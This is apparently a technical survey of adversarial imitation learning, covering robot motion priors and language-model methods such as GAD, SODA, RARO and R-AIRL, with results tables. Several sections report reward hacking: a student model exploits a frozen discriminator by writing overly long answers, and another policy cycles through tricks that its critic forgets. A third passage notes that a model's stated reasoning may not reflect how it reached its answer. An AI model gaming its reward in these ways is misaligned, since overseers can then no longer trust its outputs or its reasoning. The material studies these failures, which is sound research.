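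That divergence also gives a running estimate of how close the learner is to the expert, which a discriminator's loss does not. Boborzi and colleagues report that their method did especially well when they couldn't use the true reward to select the best policy. The method still depends on a good model of the expert. To avoid overfitting this model, they add noise to the recorded states and reduce it during training, which they say lets them fit the model to a single trajectory.

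### Motion priors and features

A score-based motion prior replaces the moving discriminator of *AMP* with a diffusion model trained once. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the original version, by Mu and colleagues (2025). As in DRAIL, a network learns to predict added noise, here in clips of reference motion:

x̃ = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

where x₀ is the clip, ε is random noise and ᾱ sets how much of the clip remains. During policy training, the method adds noise to the character's own motion at several fixed levels. The reward is high when the frozen network predicts that noise accurately. As with AMP, state-only examples are enough.

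Unlike DRAIL's network, this one has no "policy" label and never trains on the policy's behaviour. The same frozen model can be used for many tasks, whereas AMP's discriminator has to train against each new policy. But the reward doesn't fall when a movement becomes too common. Like the policy that always chooses a, a character could settle on the most typical movement in the recordings, unless it needs other movements to earn the task reward.

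Successor-feature methods compare averages instead of densities. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that describes a state, and let F_π and F_E be the discounted sums of φ over the policy's and the expert's visits. To bring them together, one can reward the policy with

r(s) = (F_E − F_π) · φ(s)

In the firm ground and sand example, φ can be two numbers that indicate which surface the walker is on. The expert's sums are 1.22 and 8.78, and the learner's are 1.76 and 8.24. Subtracting the learner's sums from the expert's gives a reward of −0.54 on firm ground and 0.54 on sand, without a classifier.

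The successor features of an action are the expected discounted sum of φ after taking it and then following the policy. Once the learner has estimated them, multiplying by F_E − F_π gives the action's value. The values therefore stay current when the reward changes, though they still become outdated when the policy changes. The method needs only states from the expert, but like apprenticeship learning, it can't correct differences that φ doesn't capture.

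*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) proposes UfO, a method for state-only examples that uses an adversary only at the end of training. UfO first trains a network on the learner's practice to predict the next state from a state and an action. It then trains the policy to choose, in each of the expert's states, an action for which the network predicts the expert's next state. These two steps alternate for most of training. Because the policy learns only from recorded states at this stage, it may choose poor actions in other states. A short adversarial stage of ten passes, with a much lower learning rate, then trains the policy through practice against a discriminator that takes the whole sequence of state changes as input.

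Gavenski and colleagues report that UfO beat the other state-only methods in five environments. They also report that UfO was better than earlier methods even without its adversarial stage, and that adding this stage raised the reward slightly and made episodes more consistent. UfO outscored its teacher, so it did not copy the teacher exactly.

### The methods compared

In the table, "optional" practice means the method can learn from recordings alone. The comparisons above include no separate results for SQIL, PWIL or successor-feature matching, so their entries in the last column give the case for them in principle.

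| Method | Needs actions | Needs practice | Trains an adversary | Where the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | Complete recordings; tasks where mistakes are easy to correct |
| GAIL, Discriminator-Actor-Critic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few expert samples; tasks where mistakes are permanent |
| GAIfO | No | Yes | Yes | Simulated robots, when actions are missing |
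| ValueDICE | Yes | Optional | Yes, a value function | One complete trajectory |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | Optional | No | Mixed results |
| SQIL | Yes | Yes | No | In principle, when a simple method is the priority |
| PWIL | No | Yes | No | In principle, when distances between states are meaningful |
| Successor features | No | Yes | No | In principle, when good features are available |
| SOIL-TDM | No | Yes | No | Choosing a policy without access to the true reward |
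| Score-based motion prior | No | Yes | No | By design, one set of motions for many tasks |
| UfO | No | Yes | Briefly, at the end | Five environments, in its developers' tests |

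## Does the method work for language models?

Adversarial training has improved small language models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) beyond what supervised training alone achieved. The gains are clearest when the model has to reason before answering but the examples contain only the answers. For ordinary chat, a simpler, non-adversarial method did about as well in a tenth of the time.

### Text as a sequence of actions

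A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy π(a|s) is the model itself. The environment only appends the token to the state, so its dynamics are known and deterministic.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of an expert's text from the tokens before it, with the loss −log π(a|s). This is behavioural cloning, and its errors can compound because the model continues its own text when generating, instead of the expert's. If the model has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful error at each token, 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one. The expert's text rarely shows how to correct such errors.

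Each state contains all the earlier actions, so a complete answer shows every token the writer chose. A discriminator can therefore judge whole answers without losing information. For an answer y to a prompt x, the optimal logit is

log [ p_E(y|x) / π(y|x) ] = Σₜ log [ p_E(yₜ|x, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ|x, earlier tokens) ]

where p_E is the expert's distribution.

Training still requires reinforcement learning, because choosing a token is a discrete step and the discriminator's gradient can't pass back through it. SeqGAN, a text generator from 2017, was trained against a discriminator using policy gradients. Recent methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

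A program can check the final answer to many math problems, and GRPO can use the result as its reward. No program can check a poem or a financial analysis, but experts have published many examples of both. A discriminator could turn those examples into a reward for the model's attempts.

### Copying a closed model

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and outsiders can get its text but not its token probabilities. The students learned from its answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations.

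The method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Its discriminator is a copy of the student that outputs a score for a whole answer instead of the next token. Its loss compares two answers to the same prompt:

−log sigmoid( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

Here D is an unbounded score and also the student's reward. For each prompt, the D that minimises the average loss is the log density ratio plus a constant. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant has no effect. GAD's reward is therefore equivalent to the plain logit, which corresponds to the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a toy experiment, GAD's student concentrated on some of the teacher's common outputs while a fine-tuned student covered all of them, as expected from that divergence.

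The student and the discriminator both need a warm-up before adversarial training. The student first trains on the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning, and the discriminator trains alongside it. When Ye and colleagues skipped the student's warm-up, the score of a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could tell the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below that of fine-tuning alone.

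These scores come from GPT-4o, which wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then rated both that answer and the student's. A score of 50 means it rated the two equally. GAD beat fine-tuning in all 20 combinations of five students and four sets of test prompts, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

A high score doesn't show close imitation, however. GAD's largest student scored 52.1 on the main test set, above the teacher's 51.7. But its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student, and GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail. The fine-tuned student's answers also shared more short phrases with the teacher's. GAD's student was therefore less like the teacher in length and wording than the fine-tuned student was, though it may have been closer in qualities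 that GPT-4o and the human raters scored highly.

### Is the adversary necessary?

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a fixed set of comparisons. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the untrained student and pairs it with the teacher's answer, which it always treats as the preferred one. After a brief warm-up on the teacher's answers, the student trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

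The earlier example of a frozen discriminator ended badly, with a policy that always chose action a. DPO avoids this by pulling the student towards a reference, here the model after warm-up. If the student could represent any distribution, training would end at

q(y|x) ∝ q_w(y|x) × [ p(y|x) / q₀(y|x) ]^(1/β)

where p is the teacher, q₀ the untrained student, q_w the reference and β the strength of the pull. Suppose the teacher picks a 80% of the time, and the student picks it 50% of the time both before and after warm-up. With β = 1 the student ends at exactly 80%. With β = 0.5 it ends at 94%. So a single round of comparisons can be enough in principle, although most settings overshoot.

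The table averages the GPT-4o scores over four sets of test prompts. The teacher's average was 50.3.

| Student | Untrained | Fine-tuned | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of the 16 comparisons. With SODA, training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 on the same eight processors and used 27% less memory. The GAD scores come from Ye and colleagues' published results rather than a new run, so small differences in set-up could account for some of SODA's lead.

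Collecting fresh answers from the partly trained student made SODA worse. The smaller Qwen model's score on the main test set fell from 49.2 to 47.8 when the fresh answers came from step 200. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that these answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so rejecting all of them gives a weaker signal. They expect the same problem with students of about 72 billion parameters or more, whose first answers may already rival the teacher's.

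### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many expert texts show a result without the thinking behind it. Fine-tuning on such answers doesn't teach a model to reason before it answers. Ideally, training would raise the total probability of the expert's answer a to question q,

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(z, a|q)

where z is the model's reasoning. But there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to add up.

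Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum by training against a critic that judges only answers. Their method is called RARO, for relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic receives the question, the policy's answer and the expert's answer, without being told which is which. It also reasons before choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. The rewards on the two mathematical tasks were:

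| Critic's verdict | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| The expert's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic that maximises its reward should declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%, because a tie gives it a reward of 0.55. Once it can't tell the answers apart, guessing would give it only 0.5 on average, so it declares a tie. The policy then gets a reward of 0.6 each time instead of a random 0 or 1.

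RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic, and updates it on both kinds of output together. Half of the critic's training comparisons use stored answers from earlier policies, so that it can still detect the tricks those policies used. Sharing the model also limits the extra time per training step. Each step took 15% longer than in ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker on one task and 32% longer on another, though RARO also needed more steps.

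Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks:

- Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers.
- DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems.
- The poetry task used about 40,000 published poems, for which GPT-5 wrote matching prompts. GPT-5 also judged the results.

The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning and three other methods that use no checker. In "self-written explanations", the untrained model explains each expert answer and is then fine-tuned on the explanations. "Answer likelihood" rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model. The Countdown experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the other tasks used a 7-billion-parameter one.

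| Method | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poetry score (0–100) | Preferred to expert's poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Self-written explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Answer likelihood | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
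| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

RARO beat every method that had no checker. On Countdown, the trained model tries a combination, computes the result and tries another if it is wrong. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy from 33.1% to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%.

DPO's poor results suggest that SODA's success at chat may not carry over to tasks like these. The preferred answers here contained no reasoning, so DPO may have trained the model to reason less.

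The mathematical tasks are a weaker test of learning without a checker than they seem. The critic is told to judge which answer is correct, so it can use the model's existing knowledge of mathematics. On Countdown, it can do the arithmetic. Where a problem has one right answer, answers could also be checked against the expert's. Poetry is the only one of the three tasks that really lacks a checker, and its scores depend on GPT-5's subjective judgments.

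### How far does this resemble learning from states alone?

Cai and colleagues don't compare their setting with state-only imitation, but the two have something in common. A video shows a robot's movements and leaves out the torques, while RARO's examples show answers and leave out the reasoning. In both cases the discriminator judges the visible part, and reinforcement learning has to find a hidden part that produces it. The chain rule also applies:

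KL over (z, a) = KL over a + average KL over z given a

The last term plays the role of the inverse dynamics disagreement, and the critic can't reduce it.

For robots this term is often close to zero, because a movement nearly determines the force that produced it. It is much harder to infer a language model's reasoning from its answer. The expression 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) = 24 could come from a systematic search or from a lucky guess. The policy's reasoning may therefore be completely different from the expert's even if their answers match perfectly.

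The missing reasoning also differs in kind from a robot's missing torques. Torques act on the world between one recorded state and the next, so the robot must reproduce their effects step by step. Reasoning comes before the answer, and an expert such as a poet may never have put it into words. In RARO this difference does no harm if only the answer matters. But if a reader relies on the reasoning to understand how the model reached its answer, the reward does nothing to make that account accurate.

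### A reward for each token

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses examples that include the expert's reasoning. Its discriminator gives each token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, and the reward is the logit of D. The method is called R-AIRL, after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier that, unlike AIRL's, doesn't contain the policy's action probability.

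The labels also differ from the usual ones. The positive examples are the expert's texts and any of the policy's texts that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the policy's other texts and copies of the expert's texts with deliberate mistakes added. This makes the discriminator less likely to rely only on the expert's style, but it brings back a form of answer checking.

Fanconi and colleagues trained the discriminator on the last token only, on every fifteenth token, or on all tokens. To stabilise training, they stored recent examples in a replay buffer, updated the discriminator three times per policy update, and clipped extreme rewards. Clipping made little difference. On grade-school mathematics, one model scored between 52% and 58% with five different clipping limits and 58% without clipping.

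They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). Average accuracy over the three models was:

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| R-AIRL, last token | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| R-AIRL, every fifteenth token | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
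| R-AIRL, all tokens | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

The last-token reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Its gains on GSM8K were large, but elsewhere they were at most 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so part of the gap on GSM8K could exist because fine-tuning made the models worse, as it did on DeepMath.

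Scoring every token made training less stable, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 38.4%. The policy update also discards most of the detail that might have helped the learner find which step went wrong. It averages the token rewards over each text and then makes every token in that text more or less likely by the same amount.

### Ranking answers with the critic

A learned reward can also be used after training to choose among several answers. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest average reward. This improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, with a median gain of 2.5 percentage points over choosing at random. The model whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4% gained the most, 17.4 points, but still reached only 55.7%.

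The rewards transferred well. Ranking a fine-tuned model's answers by reward helped in all 18 combinations tested, including those where the reward came from a different subject. When there were more answers to choose from, majority voting became a strong alternative, but weighting each vote by the reward worked best.

Cai and colleagues instead ran knockout tournaments in which RARO's critic compared answers in pairs. With 16 answers, the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Both critics had learned something about correctness as well as about who wrote the answer, and these policies were still well short of matching the expert. GAIL's discriminator would be a poor choice for selecting answers from a policy that did match the expert, because its output would then be constant.

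The token rewards can also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one wrong number or operator into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a discriminator trained on all tokens, the drop was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the discriminator had trained on artificial mistakes of the same kinds, so natural errors may be harder to locate.

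### Style instead of correctness

A critic can tell the expert from the policy by features unrelated to the purpose of the task, as in Christiano's star-collecting game. Fanconi and colleagues measured this on GSM8K with a model of 3 billion parameters. When they labelled texts only by who wrote them, the reward's correlation was 0.28 with correct formatting and 0.18 with correct answers. The trained model got 31% of the questions right.

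Accuracy rose to 56% when the labels took into account whether an answer agreed with the expert's. Adding the expert texts with deliberate mistakes barely changed accuracy, but the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and the correlation with formatting fell to 0.11. This remedy requires final answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for essays or poems.

Readers can't reliably tell what the critic rewards from its explanations either. Cai and colleagues say its preferences are hard to reduce to a stable set of criteria and can differ greatly between stages of training. *TAD* (2026) describes a more transparent alternative, ROPD, which scores answers against written criteria drawn from differences between teacher and student.

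### Exploiting a weak critic

To test what happens when the discriminator stops learning, Ye and colleagues trained one on the answers of a fine-tuned student, froze it, and then trained the student on its score. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. The team reports no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. GAD's answers were still longer than the teacher's, and they chose which saved model to evaluate partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length.

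Continually updating the critic doesn't always keep training stable. Without stored answers from earlier policies, RARO's policy cycled through tricks that the critic kept forgetting. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing widely, until the critic constantly output ties and the policy stopped learning. With the smallest model, accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4% without the stored answers, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for fine-tuning. On poetry, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated even with the stored answers, although the poems' scores tended to rise.

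### Mistakes the critic can't detect

A critic must be able to tell good work from bad to reward correctness. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, it rated every comparison a tie, and accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.9%. Reasoning evidently let the critic detect differences it otherwise missed.

The difficulty of checking answers may also explain some of RARO's shortfall. On Countdown, where checking an answer takes a line of arithmetic, RARO scored 3.3 points lower than training with a real checker. On DeepMath, where checking often means solving the problem again, it scored 6.7 to 9.6 points lower, depending on model size. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only indirect evidence.

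For two of Fanconi and colleagues' models, a correct answer on GSM8K received a higher reward than a wrong one in 70% to 82% of pairs. On the broader questions of MMLU-Pro, the figure was 60% to 71%. Chance would be 50% on both.

A larger discriminator can lower the student's performance. When Ye and colleagues paired their 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8, which they attribute to an imbalance between the two models. A more capable discriminator may judge responses more accurately, but it can also find more ways to tell the student from the teacher, including differences that don't matter.
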